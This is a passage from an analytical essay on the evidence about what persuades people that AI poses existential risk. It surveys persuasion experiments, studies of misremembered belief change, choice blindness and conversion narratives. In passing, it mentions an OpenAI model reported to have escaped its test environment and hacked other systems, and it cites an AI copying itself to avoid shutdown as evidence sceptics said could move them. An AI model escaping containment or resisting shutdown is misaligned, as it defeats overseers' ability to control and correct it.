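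Accepting every step did not guarantee worry either. Someone looking through the data found four people who gave the maximum answer to the questions about human-level AI within a century, AI hostility and a machine victory, but rated their concern at 1 or 2. Another reader pointed out that people were supposed to answer one question assuming no particular efforts to prevent the outcome. The four may have expected clever people to deal with the problem.

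Only about 2 per cent of participants had never heard of the debate, and 60 per cent claimed at least a fairly good knowledge of it. Among the 38 per cent who knew only a little, concern rose by 0.8 points, which Alexander did not consider very different from 0.5. Better-informed participants were more worried to begin with. The correlation was 0.47, about twice as strong as the one Field later found among experts. Many participants had therefore had years in which to be convinced by something else, which left less room for an essay to raise their concern.

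A month later, about two-thirds of the effect remained. The average had risen by about 0.5 points and then fallen by about 0.2. The drop was larger among readers of Cantor's essay, which Alexander attributed to noise.

### Politeness and missing readers

The commenter suntzuanime objected that participants could easily tell whether their essay was about AI risk, and that some might have raised their answers out of politeness. Alexander replied that participants kept writing to ask what their essay had to do with AI risk. He had also let half the sample skip the questions before reading, so that they had no earlier number to raise. Their answers followed the same pattern as everyone else's.

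Suntzuanime was not satisfied and asked whether the result would hold up if "someone less beloved" ran the experiment. The objection was reasonable, because people can become more willing to agree with a claim simply because someone they like has argued for it, whether or not they wrote down a number first. Alexander hoped to repeat the questions after a year, when people would have forgotten which essay they had read but would still know their date of birth. Two participants replied that they would certainly remember which essay they had read.

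The results after a month are better evidence that participants weren't just being polite about the essay than the skipped questions are. Politeness should wear off at least partly in four weeks, though participants still knew who was asking.

Only 2,347 people completed the second survey, a loss of about 35 per cent. A commenter, Danielfrank, suggested that the missing readers might have found the subject repellent, in which case the essays would have seemed persuasive only because the unpersuaded had left. Alexander answered that the half-point rise came from questions people answered on the same day, before anyone could drop out of the follow-up.

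That keeps dropout from biasing the half-point change, but not the claim that two-thirds of it lasted. If unmoved readers were less likely to come back, those who remained would look more persuaded than the original group. Dropout could also make the remaining readers look less persuaded, since people sometimes avoid a subject because it frightens them, as another commenter pointed out. One participant said he missed the second survey because he didn't read the blog regularly.

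### Headlines, short arguments and a talk

Three experiments reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) partly answer Suntzuanime's question about a less beloved experimenter. The 10,800 participants, from the United States and Britain, were recruited through Prolific, an online panel, so they were not trying to please a blogger they liked. Some saw five headlines with opening text about AI as a threat to human existence. Others saw headlines about present harms or about benefits, and a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ only in content.

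On a scale from 1 to 5, the headlines about existential risk raised people's belief that AI could cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points in one experiment and 0.25 in another. On a scale from 1 to 10, the rise was 0.31, but it was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about bias, misinformation and lost jobs, and people remained more concerned about these than about extinction.

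An informal poll produced a smaller shift. For AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, Katja Grace and Nathan Young asked Americans how likely advanced AI was to drive humanity extinct or largely disempower it. They then showed each person one short argument and asked again. In the main round of 500 people, 20 per cent raised their estimate, 15 per cent lowered it and 65 per cent kept it the same. The average rise was about 1.3 percentage points.

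Some of the 15 per cent who went down may have disliked the argument, but people often change their answers at random when asked the same question twice. If chance explains all of the decreases and caused just as many increases, then three-quarters of the people who went up would have done so anyway, and only about one in twenty of all participants moved because of what they read. The others who went up could still sincerely say that the argument had convinced them.

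The closest thing to a test of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* used a talk instead of the book. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes, discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin for another 35, and then took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares anonymous answers from the 89 people who completed surveys both before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance that largely unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 did not change it.

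How much they moved depended on what they already knew:

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers therefore changed their views the most, whereas Alexander's blog readers had hardly changed theirs. We would expect this if arguments are what convince people, because people can only learn an argument once. The expert row depends on just two people who changed their answers, so it provides almost no evidence.

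But the newcomers were already worried before the talk. Kestin and Soares found no significant link between how much people had heard about the arguments and how high their first estimate was. The audience's median was around 50 per cent, ten times the median that AI researchers had given to a similar question in 2023. Something other than familiarity with the arguments had made the newcomers worried, and it probably helped bring them to a talk with that title.

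The event had no control group, the second survey came straight afterwards, and Kestin and Soares, who wrote the paper, had both been on stage. They acknowledge that people who have just heard an hour-long argument that AI is dangerous may feel some pressure to give higher estimates of the danger. Average confidence rose along with the estimates, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale. They take this as a sign that beliefs really changed, though a good talk can also make people surer of a view they have not examined much.

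Dividing each change by the full length of its scale gives a rough way to compare these studies:

| Study | What people got | Change | Share of the scale | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander | One essay | 0.5 on 1–10 | 6% | A month later, with about two-thirds left |
| Hoes and Gilardi | Five headlines | 0.25–0.28 on 1–5 | 6–7% | In the same survey |
| AI Impacts | One short argument | 1.3 percentage points | 1% | In the same survey |
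| Kestin and Soares | A talk and discussion | 6 percentage points | 6% | Straight after the event |

The questions differ too much for the similarity of the figures to mean much. Still, the figures suggest that a single exposure moves the average person by a few per cent of the scale, and that reading an essay for an hour does not clearly have a larger effect than reading five headlines.

*AI x-risk in the news* reports a much larger increase. It is a set of surveys from the Existential Risk Observatory, which studies how to raise public awareness of the danger. After an item from The Economist, the median level of concern rose by more than 2.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Medians can exaggerate how much opinion changed. At Harvard, the median answer moved from 40–60 per cent to 60–80 per cent, an apparent jump of 20 points, while the average rose by 6.

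Field tried the same thing on experts in the 2025 survey. Each expert read one randomly assigned text: an excerpt from Stuart Russell, an excerpt from Bill Joy's 2000 warning, an excerpt from Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness" (a vivid forecast of the near future), or a WIRED article about AI that did not discuss extinction. They rated nine statements before and after reading. Their answers shifted only slightly, and the result was inconclusive.

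Field had 111 participants and four passages, so about 28 people read each one. A shift of 6 per cent of the scale, which is what Alexander's essays produced, would be about a quarter of a point on Field's five-point scale. Groups of 28 are too small to reveal a change of that size reliably, so the experts may have been just as persuadable as the blog readers.

Experiments on scenarios are smaller still. In *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, 42 people from a LessWrong channel on Telegram estimated the chances of four kinds of cooperation between the United States and China. About half of them first imagined being an American president who learns that China has made an AI breakthrough. The experiment measured what they expected governments to do, so it could not show whether a story like *AI 2027* makes people believe in AI risk.

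### Liking a text without believing it

In 2022 Vael Gates and Collin Burns ran a pilot study to learn which introductions to AI safety suited machine-learning researchers. They asked 28 researchers who had published at the field's main conferences to rate several pieces from 1 to 7 on how much they liked each piece, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

The researchers liked Jacob Steinhardt's blog posts most, followed by a recorded talk by Gates and an article by Sam Bowman, then pieces by John Schulman and Russell. Ajeya Cotra's writing ranked below these, and Carlsmith's ranked last. Gates and Burns noted that Cotra and Carlsmith were popular with effective altruists. The researchers preferred technical pieces by people in their own field. They wanted empirical evidence and complained about philosophy, speculation and an emphasis on fear.

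The results don't show which texts were most persuasive, because nobody asked the researchers whether they had changed their minds. Carlsmith sets out the whole argument premise by premise, but Steinhardt's posts barely mention alignment and don't explicitly claim that AI could end humanity. A sceptic could therefore give the posts the highest score for agreement and remain a sceptic. One commenter pointed out that an article without any mention of AI risk could have ranked first.

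The ratings are still useful to someone choosing what to send a colleague, because a reader who gives up early won't reach the later arguments. But they probably also reflect who wrote each piece. Another commenter suggested swapping the names, so that a well-known machine-learning researcher appeared to have written Cotra's essay. Gates agreed that status mattered but doubted that they would have the time, money or participants to test it.

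Field's experts rated Russell's excerpt most favourably, but there was no clear sign that it had changed their views. Hyvärinen had responded to Russell's book in much the same way.

One of the eleven arguments in the AI Impacts poll was a sham. Grace and Young introduced it as a reason to think that AI might threaten humanity, but it argued only that AI might contribute substantially to producing music. Participants rated it the third most compelling, but it ranked third from bottom at raising their estimates, which is closer to where a sham argument should rank.

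In an early round, each argument came with counterarguments underneath. Of 40 people, 21 lowered their estimates of the risk, often while saying they found the argument fairly compelling, and only 7 raised them. One participant in the polls rated an argument 4 out of 5 and cut their estimate from 26 per cent to 0. So people who call a book on AI risk compelling may mean that it was well made, that it held their attention or that they could see the point, and they may still think the danger is lower than they did before reading it.

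The argument from expert opinion did worst, which was surprising given how often campaigners use it. This may be because of its wording, which cited experts who put the chance of extinction at about 5 per cent. Participants' initial estimates averaged 24 per cent, with a median of 11, so a reader who trusted the experts would have had good reason to worry less.

Some newer tests measure which messages people prefer. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) repeatedly showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages about AI, drawn from 18 on six themes, and asked them to pick the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs ranked first, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk ranked last. The researchers, who work for communications and policy groups, conclude that campaigners should talk about present harms instead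 of extinction.

Trippenbach and colleagues' method forces people to rank the messages, so one theme has to come last even if all six are effective. It can't show that messages about extinction fail to change beliefs, and Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about extinction did change them a little. Trippenbach and colleagues also suggest, as a question for further research, that most people push away reminders of death and that people already in AI safety are unusual in being able to face them. If this is right, people who write about being converted by something they read already had an unusual temperament before they read it.

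In July and August 2026, the polling firm Engagious tested messages on focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women. In such sessions, people typically turn a dial to show approval or disapproval as they listen. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with jobs, data centres and harm to children, moving on to the OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked others, and only then raising future catastrophes. This combination seems to have appealed to all four groups, but a dial records how people feel about a sentence while they hear it.

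*We've automated x-risk-pilling people* (MikhailSamin, 2025) describes a chatbot that argues that AI is dangerous and then asks users how helpful its message was, on a scale from "Not at all" to "Completely changed my mind". The 24 ratings had a median of 5, which is hard to interpret because the low end of the scale describes helpfulness and the high end describes a change of mind. One person who gave a zero explained that they were already convinced.

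### Weeks of argument

In February and March 2022, before the pilot study, Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, 92 of them chosen from submissions to two leading conferences. Gates presented the arguments about alignment and instrumental goals and, unlike in an essay, could discuss each researcher's objections. Field later used 42 of the transcripts to write the statements for the survey.

Five or six months after the interviews, 51 per cent of the researchers followed up said the conversation had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 per cent said it had led them to do something new at work. ChatGPT did not yet exist, so it can't explain these answers. But a lasting effect may be small, and it may not have made them more worried. The researchers were also reporting on their own past beliefs, and there was no comparison group of similar researchers who had not been interviewed.

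The 51 per cent is less impressive beside the AI Impacts poll, in which 35 per cent of people changed the number they gave after reading one short argument, and the average hardly moved. The 15 per cent who acted may not have been the people whose beliefs changed most. In experiments on nearly 18,000 people, the chatbot messages that most changed attitudes to a petition were not reliably the ones that most increased signing.

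The transcripts contain some better evidence. Thirty researchers said at some point that people would never build artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches humans in every area. Nine of them also estimated when it might arrive. In the four cases Gates's team checked, the estimate came later in the conversation, which suggests these four changed their minds while talking. Gates also asked 58 people whether they had changed their mind about anything during the interview, and 24 said yes. However, Gates tended not to ask people who seemed frustrated or unlikely to have changed their mind.

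The most thorough attempt to change minds through discussion was a 2022 tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran between experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. The experts considered extinction from AI much more likely than the superforecasters did, and neither side persuaded the other much. Alexander suggested that many participants had never heard the arguments before and couldn't absorb them in a couple of months while also working on a dozen other questions.

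*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how the institute tried again in April and May 2023, this time on AI alone. The researchers recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were worried about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and other members of the EA community had recommended the worried experts. For eight weeks the two groups read background material, made forecasts and argued online and by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried expert spent 31.

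| Median chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Worried experts | 25% | 20% |

Nearly all of the change in estimates came from the worried experts, and the discussion did not account for all of it. Six of them lowered their estimates, and three of those six credited the attention that AI risk had begun to receive from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

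The sceptics had understood the case for worry. Each group could summarise the other's case well, during the project and in later surveys. The sceptics spent two working weeks on the question and still put the danger at about one in 800, so Field's suggestion that scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the literature doesn't fit them.

Both the sceptics and the worried experts thought powerful AI had about a 90 per cent chance of arriving by 2100. They defined it as AI that outperforms people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields. But the median worried expert expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The sceptics put the chance of AI causing extinction or some other very severe harm within the next thousand years at 30 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for the worried experts.

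Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to each side's starting assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps. The worried experts were more willing to rely on such arguments, and they started from the fact that humans had often wiped out the large mammals when they arrived on most continents. A reader who thinks that long chains of reasoning usually go wrong will not be much persuaded by a book that shows its conclusion follows from its premises.

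Only 22 people took part, and they were chosen because they disagreed strongly. Undecided readers would probably move more, as the newcomers at Harvard did. The sceptics also said that certain evidence, mostly demonstrations, might change their minds. One of the best examples was a finding, before 2030, that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. But Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning whether this had happened would narrow a typical disagreement only from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points.

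Each group also said it would learn a lot from whether its own peers changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is more likely sensible inference than conformity, since a trusted peer who changes position has probably learned something new.

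## How well people remember changing their minds

The researchers who assigned people something to read could ask for their opinions beforehand. Most people who say a book convinced them of AI risk have no record of their earlier opinions and must rely on memory. To give an accurate account, they have to remember what they used to believe and also know why it changed. Someone can correctly remember that they once dismissed AI risk and still be wrong about what changed their mind.

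### Remembering the old belief

People who write an essay against their own view, in conditions that make them feel they freely chose to do so, usually move towards the view in the essay. Bem and McConnell (1970) used this method to change people's opinions, then asked them what they had thought a week earlier. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) report in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that a comparison group remembered accurately, but those who had changed their minds said they had thought the same a week earlier as they did now.

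Goethals and Reckman (1973) asked American high school students about 30 social issues, including whether to bus children between schools to achieve racial integration. A week or two later, they put the students into groups of three who agreed about busing. A fourth student in each group, secretly working for the researchers, argued persistently for the other side. Most of the students who had supported busing ended up opposing it.

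Goethals and Reckman then asked everyone to recall their original answers, and warned that they would check. On average, the students who had originally supported busing remembered opposing it, and more strongly than the students who really had opposed it. None of them said the discussion had changed their mind. Most said it had made them more aware of the issues or had supported what they already thought.

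Unlike those two experiments, the two in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change* (Wolfe and Williams, 2018) involved reading. Early in the semester, psychology students rated how strongly they believed that spanking is an effective way to discipline a child. Wolfe and Williams invited back students with strong views, 128 for the first experiment and 117 for the second. Between 6 and 11 weeks after the first rating, each student read a text of about 1,900 words that presented only one side of the research, randomly assigned to support or oppose the student's own view. The students then rated their belief again and tried to recall their original rating.

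The scale ran from 1 to 9. Wolfe and Williams reversed the scores of students who believed in spanking, so a low number in the table always means a firm original view, and 5 means being unsure.

| Experiment and text | Belief before | Belief after reading | Earlier belief, as remembered |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, opposing text | 2.23 | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| First, agreeing text | 2.06 | 2.48 | 2.48 |
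| Second, opposing text | 2.18 | 3.92 | 3.48 |
| Second, agreeing text | 2.33 | 2.65 | 2.75 |

In the first experiment, the opposing text moved readers by about 1.8 points, but their new beliefs differed from the old ones they remembered holding by only 0.4. The second experiment gave almost the same result.

Reading caused only part of this change. People who give an extreme answer tend to give a slightly milder one when asked again, and the students who read a text they agreed with also drifted a little towards the middle. Subtracting that drift leaves, in both experiments, a shift of about 1.4 points in what students believed and about 0.9 in what they remembered believing before. So the students failed to remember nearly two-thirds of the change the text produced.

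Understanding the text did not seem to help students remember their old belief. Wolfe and Williams tested how well students recognised sentences from the text and, in the second experiment, how many of its arguments they could list. Neither measure was clearly related to how accurately they remembered their old belief. Readers who can explain the arguments in *Superintelligence* may therefore be no better than other readers at remembering their earlier views.

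The psychologist Michael Ross proposed in 1989 that people work out what they used to think by starting from what they think now and asking themselves whether they are likely to have changed. If they assume that their views on a subject are stable, they conclude that they always thought roughly the same thing. Another possibility is that the new belief comes to mind more easily because they have just read about it.

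Hyvärinen's friends told her that they had always known AI was important. Ross's theory predicts the same answer from people who had changed their minds without noticing, so such a remark is weaker evidence than it looks that someone's earlier leanings were confirmed. The reader with the Goodreads log remembered his childhood beliefs more specifically, but he too was looking back as an adult who already worried about AI.

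The students in these experiments probably had less to remember than many people who write about AI risk. Few were likely to have children, and some may have formed an opinion about spanking only when they filled out the first questionnaire. Someone who spent years telling friends that AI risk was nonsense would have those conversations to remember. But the students had to think back only a few weeks, whereas Wise was writing about reasons she had held eleven years earlier.

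Wolfe and Williams point out that asking people directly whether they have changed their minds relies on the same faulty memory, and that the errors can go the other way. In some experiments, people who read arguments on both sides of a controversial issue report that their views have become more extreme, but researchers who measure the views before and after usually don't find this. The AI researchers whom Vael Gates's team followed up were answering a direct question of this kind, so the share whose beliefs changed could be lower or higher than they reported.

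### Knowing why it changed

Nisbett and Wilson argued that people have little or no direct access to the causes of their own judgements. On their view, a person who explains why they changed their mind is choosing a cause that seems plausible, much as an outsider would.

In one experiment, Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby in the bath. Some students read a version without a passage about the baby's messy crib, some without a physical description of the baby, and some without either. Removing the passages made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the extract. But 86 per cent of those who had read the crib passage said it had made the extract more moving. Students who saw the passages only after reading a version without them predicted almost exactly the same effects.

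A reader who says that the paperclip machine convinced them could be making the same mistake. It is vivid and easy to remember, and anyone asked to guess which part of Bostrom's argument changes minds might well choose it. Testing whether it did would require a comparison with similar readers whose copy left it out. Alexander came fairly close to this by comparing four essays on AI, and found little sign that the particular steps in their arguments mattered.

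People can also overlook the real cause when it is right in front of them. In a 1931 experiment, the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling and asked people to tie them together. The cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. When people got stuck, Maier walked past and casually set one of the cords swinging. They typically tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum within 45 seconds.

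Fewer than a third of them mentioned Maier's hint, even after persistent questioning. One, a psychology professor, said he had pictured monkeys swinging through trees. Maier also showed some people a useless hint before the useful one, and all of them credited the useless one.

People also use their own life stories to explain what they did. In an experiment by Nisbett and Stanley Schachter, some students took a dummy pill that they believed would cause palpitations and trembling. They accepted four times as much electric shock as students who had no pill to blame for these symptoms. When the experimenter asked why they had taken so much, a typical student said that he used to build radios at 13 or 14 and had perhaps got used to shocks. That may well be true, but some of the students who took less shock had presumably built radios too. An adult who is asked why they worry about AI can just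 as easily recall a childhood interest in science fiction or computers.

The finding most relevant to AI risk may come from Bibb Latané and John Darley, who showed in many experiments that people are less likely to help someone in distress when others are present. When they asked participants about this "subtly, directly, tactfully, bluntly", the participants always denied that the others had affected them. If people generally underestimate the influence of those around them, they will give friends too little credit for convincing them of AI risk and books too much. But it is unusually embarrassing to admit that you ignored a person having a seizure because others did, and people may be more willing to admit that a friend influenced their opinions, as Wise readily did.

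### When people get the reasons right

Nisbett and Wilson admit several weaknesses in their studies. They picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions turned out no better than the participants'. Some people may have denied a cause to avoid looking silly. Others may have been right that something else mattered more, because the cause under study might have been necessary but not sufficient. Nisbett and Wilson don't claim to have shown that people can never report their reasons accurately.

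*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) goes further, arguing that their review of earlier research was selective and that their own data could reflect what participants thought the experimenters wanted. This is a reasonable worry about the Updike experiment. If a psychologist shows you one passage and asks how it affected you, you may assume it had some effect.

The 1981 critique also objects to a central part of their case, the similarity between participants' explanations and outsiders' guesses. The answers could match because both groups were guessing, or because the participants knew the answer and the outsiders guessed correctly, so similarity alone doesn't show which happened. In the Updike experiment, however, comparing the versions gave independent evidence that both groups were wrong.

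Even if Nisbett and Wilson's theory is correct, people will often be right about what changed their minds. The theory predicts accurate reports when the real cause is easy to notice and would plausibly have that effect. A clear argument in a book meets both conditions, so if one did convince Tallinn, he was probably in a good position to say so.

But someone influenced by something less obvious might give the same account. Suppose that one reader follows an argument and accepts it, while another reads it but is swayed by admiration for the friend who lent them the book. Both could sincerely say that the argument convinced them, and nothing in their accounts would show that the second reader was wrong. The theory gives more reason to believe someone who mentions an implausible influence. Tobes, for example, included the winter darkness among the possible causes of his sense of doom.

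Reports that people make while thinking something through are generally more reliable than explanations they give later, because people have had less time to forget steps or fill them in.

### Explaining an opinion they never gave

Choice blindness is a failure to notice that somebody has switched what you chose. In the first experiments, people chose the more attractive of two faces in photographs. The experimenter sometimes handed them the other photograph and asked why they had picked it. Many didn't notice the switch and gave reasons for a choice they had not made.

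The same thing happens with moral and political opinions. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Strandberg secretly reversed two of people's answers to a survey on moral questions, and 69 per cent missed at least one change. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (2013), Hall, Strandberg and colleagues tried the same trick on voters during the 2010 Swedish election campaign, a close race between the left and right coalitions.

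The researchers first asked 160 people how they intended to vote and how far they agreed with 12 statements on subjects such as fuel tax and sick pay. The experimenter watched 113 of them fill in the form, made a fake set of answers favouring the other coalition, and stuck it over the original by sleight of hand. He then asked them to explain some of their answers.

People corrected 22 per cent of the altered answers they had to explain, and 47 per cent of people corrected none. Those who corrected an answer said they must have misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale. Only one person suspected a trick. People who described themselves as politically engaged, or certain of their views, were no better at noticing the changes.

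The explanations they gave can't have been their reasons for the original answer, because the original answer was the opposite. Yet the explanations were often well informed and coherent. So when a writer gives excellent reasons for believing in AI risk, that is good evidence that they can defend the belief, but much weaker evidence that those reasons led them to it.

The experimenter then added up the altered answers to show which coalition each person favoured, and asked again how they would vote. On a 100-millimetre scale, they moved an average of 15.9 millimetres towards the side the fake answers supported, compared with 1.7 in the group whose answers he did not alter. One in ten switched coalitions. Hall and colleagues report that 48 per cent were willing to consider switching, but that figure includes 12 per cent who were undecided both before and after.

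An Argentine replication partly failed. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (2017), Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues used trained magicians to repeat the trick on 56 people in Buenos Aires shortly before the second round of the 2015 presidential election. People again missed most of the changes, correcting 40 per cent of the altered answers they had to justify. But nobody who had favoured one of the candidates changed their vote. The 3,106 people who finished an online version let 55 per cent of the altered answers stand, and the trick again had no significant effect on how they planned to vote.

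The online participants were also less confident about altered answers than about genuine ones, even when they didn't ask to change them. They seem to have partly sensed that something was wrong. The failure to notice altered answers is the more reliable finding, while the effect on votes may depend on the country, the election or how strongly people identify with a side. About half of the Swedes who were not influenced mentioned their ideology or past voting as a reason to ignore the result.

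People who misremember an opinion can also come to hold it. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues asked 140 people about Swedish political issues and reversed two of each person's answers. Half of the participants only confirmed the answers on the screen, while the other half also explained why they held each view. Participants corrected about half of the changes. When they rated the issues again a week later, both groups had moved towards the false answers, and those who had given explanations had moved considerably further. A second experiment with 232 people gave the same results.

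Explaining a belief can strengthen it. People who are worried about AI often have to explain why, in job applications, talks to student groups or arguments with relatives. Each time, they may become surer of the belief and of the reasons they happen to give for it. This doesn't happen to everyone. Hyvärinen spent weeks on a course talking like a more confident version of herself and stayed unconvinced.

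### Conversion stories

Sociologists of religion have faced a similar problem for decades, because much of what they know about conversion comes from converts. Comparing their findings with accounts of AI risk can help explain the form of these stories, but it has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous, since a person can tell a completely conventional story about coming to believe something true.

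Beckford (1978), in *Accounting for Conversion*, studied Jehovah's Witnesses in Britain. They tended to describe their conversion as slow, deliberate progress through study, without sudden emotion. This matched their organisation's teaching on how people come to the truth. Evangelical Christians, whose churches expect a moment of rebirth, often describe one. Beckford concluded that converts' accounts follow a model supplied by their group, so sociologists can't treat them as neutral reports of what happened.

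The rationalist community also believes that people who meet an argument should look hard for a flaw and, if they can't find one, accept the conclusion even if it is strange. Tallinn describes searching for a bug, and Muehlhauser describes spending a week looking for counterarguments. These accounts may be accurate, and Tallinn's early email supports part of his. But they also describe what a member of this community would be proud to have done, so someone persuaded mainly by friends would have a reason to remember being persuaded by the argument instead.

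*The Sociology of Conversion* (Snow and Machalek, 1984) reviews research showing that converts reinterpret their past from their current point of view, dropping some events and giving others a new meaning. For example, they may come to see a dull job as a time of searching, or a chance meeting as a turning point. Snow and Machalek therefore warn against using converts' stories to find the causes of conversion; the stories are better evidence of how converts see themselves today.

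Someone who now works on AI safety could reconstruct their memories in the same way. They might have read *Superintelligence* on holiday, enjoyed it and thought little more about it for three years. Once they have the job, reading the book looks like the start of their concern about AI risk. It may really have been, but they would probably remember it as important even if it wasn't.

Heirich (1977), in *Change of Heart*, shows why converts' stories, even accurate ones, are not enough to explain their conversions. He compared Catholics who had joined a Pentecostal movement with Catholics who had not. Many people in both groups had been under personal stress, so the converts' stress is not good evidence for the popular theory that people turn to religion to cope. Contact with people in the movement distinguished the two groups better, chiefly among those already looking for a religious answer.

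Suppose that 70 out of 100 people worried about AI say they loved science fiction as children, and 65 out of 100 unworried programmers say the same. Even though the worried people have told the truth, their childhood reading explains very little of their worry. Very few accounts of AI risk come with a comparison group of this kind. Hyvärinen, who remained unconvinced, would belong in one.

People who credit reading may not always be covering for a social influence. For *Recruiting Strangers and Friends*, Jasper and Poulsen (1995) surveyed animal-rights and anti-nuclear protesters. The anti-nuclear protesters had more often come in through friends and earlier activism. Many animal-rights activists had joined without knowing anyone in the movement and gave a lot of credit to things they had read. Jasper and Poulsen argue that a "moral shock", such as learning what happens to laboratory animals,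 can outrage someone enough that they look for a group to join.

This is some of the best evidence that texts can recruit strangers. It is more convincing than a ranking of influences because people are unlikely to forget whether they knew any activists before joining. But the activists still had to judge for themselves whether reading had influenced them. The result also may not carry over to AI risk, because *Superintelligence* presents a future danger, unlike a photograph of a caged monkey.

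### Two errors that pull in opposite directions

People remember their old view as closer to their new one, which makes a real change look smaller. Telling the change as a familiar conversion story can have the opposite effect, because those stories begin with a sceptic. Ross's theory can explain both errors. People who assume they have stayed the same will remember too little change, and people in a group that admires changing your mind may assume too much.

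Imagine two people who both now rate their concern about AI risk at 8 out of 10:

| Person (invented scores) | Concern before reading | Concern now | Earlier concern, as remembered | Real change | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 3 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Ben | 6 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

The book changed Anna's view more than twice as much as it changed Ben's. Yet Anna says she always thought AI would be dangerous and the book just put it well, while Ben says he thought the whole idea was ridiculous until the book changed his life. Someone who took them at their word would classify Ben as a convert and Anna as a reader whose earlier leanings the book confirmed.

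The average reported change is 3.5, the same as the average real change, so a survey could get the overall effect of a book right while being wrong about everyone in it. Errors could also cancel out within one person's answer. If Anna's faulty memory raised her old score to 6 and retelling her story at parties lowered it back to 3, she would be right by accident.

However, Ben is much more likely to write a blog post about it, because Anna doesn't think anything happened to her. If only people like Ben publish accounts, the reported change is 6 points when the true average is 3.5. Collections of conversion stories therefore probably exaggerate how far books move people and leave out some of the people whom books moved most.

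There is better evidence that people remember a change of mind as smaller than it was than that they make it bigger when they tell the story. Psychologists have demonstrated the first error in experiments that measured people's views before the change. Evidence for the second comes mostly from sociologists who interviewed converts afterwards and could rarely check what they used to believe. Karnofsky is one of the few people in this field whose dated statements show him making his own change sound bigger. Nobody has measured how common either error is among people who worry about AI.

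### What makes an account more trustworthy

An account is most valuable if it includes a statement, made before the person read the text, of what they believed about the risk and ideally why. A record that only dates the reading, such as a Goodreads page, is much less useful. So is a statement made after finishing the book, because the person's memory of their old view may already have started to change.

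An account written within days is more reliable than one written years later, although Wolfe and Williams's students misremembered after only a few weeks. Retelling probably matters too, because someone writing the story down for the first time has had fewer chances to make it resemble the ones their friends tell.

An account is also more credible if the person names an objection they used to hold and says what made them drop it, as the founder of Lossfunk did. People can invent such details without realising it, so the details are most useful when an old post or message shows the person raising the objection. The next best evidence would be a friend who remembers arguing with them about it.

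Details that don't fit the expected story deserve extra weight. Wise's account is more believable because her reasons are unflattering. But whether a detail fits depends on the audience. Rationalists and effective altruists admire people who admit to bias, so an embarrassing confession can be part of the story they expect. Stronger evidence would be a detail that the writer's own community would prefer not to hear, such as that the famous book bored the writer.

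People give a better idea of how much a text contributed when they name it without being asked to, and also say who recommended it and what else was happening at the time. The best accounts include what the person would probably have come to believe without the text, though this can only be a guess.

A confident, well-argued account of changing one's mind may be true, but its confidence and arguments are not good reasons to believe it, even if the writer knows the literature. The Swedish voters who were most certain of their politics missed as many altered answers as anyone else, and gave fluent reasons for opinions they had never expressed. The students who understood their text best were no better than the others at remembering what they had believed before.

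## Argument or earlier leaning: comparing the cases

Each account lacks something it would need to be trustworthy, but they lack different things, so the table compares the fullest ones. It also includes David Krueger and Geoffrey Hinton, two AI researchers who became worried about AI risk without crediting any of the canonical texts. "Delay" is roughly the time between encountering the argument and feeling worried by it.

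| Person | Earlier leaning | Text | Step or reason named | Delay | People involved | Record from the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tallinn | None mentioned | Yudkowsky's essays | Machines that design better machines | Two years at most | Yudkowsky, after a first email | That email; a 2011 transcript |
| Muehlhauser | Already held the premises | Good's paragraph, via LessWrong | The same | About a week | None named | Only from after the change |
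| Wise | Loyal to global health | LessWrong | None | Six years | A friend and coworker | None |
| Tobes | Disbelief | *Superintelligence* | None singled out | Weeks, then years | A DeepMind researcher, friends | None |
| Goodreads reader | Expected extinction since childhood | *Superintelligence* | A smarter machine with other goals | None recalled | Fans of a novel on Reddit | A reading log |
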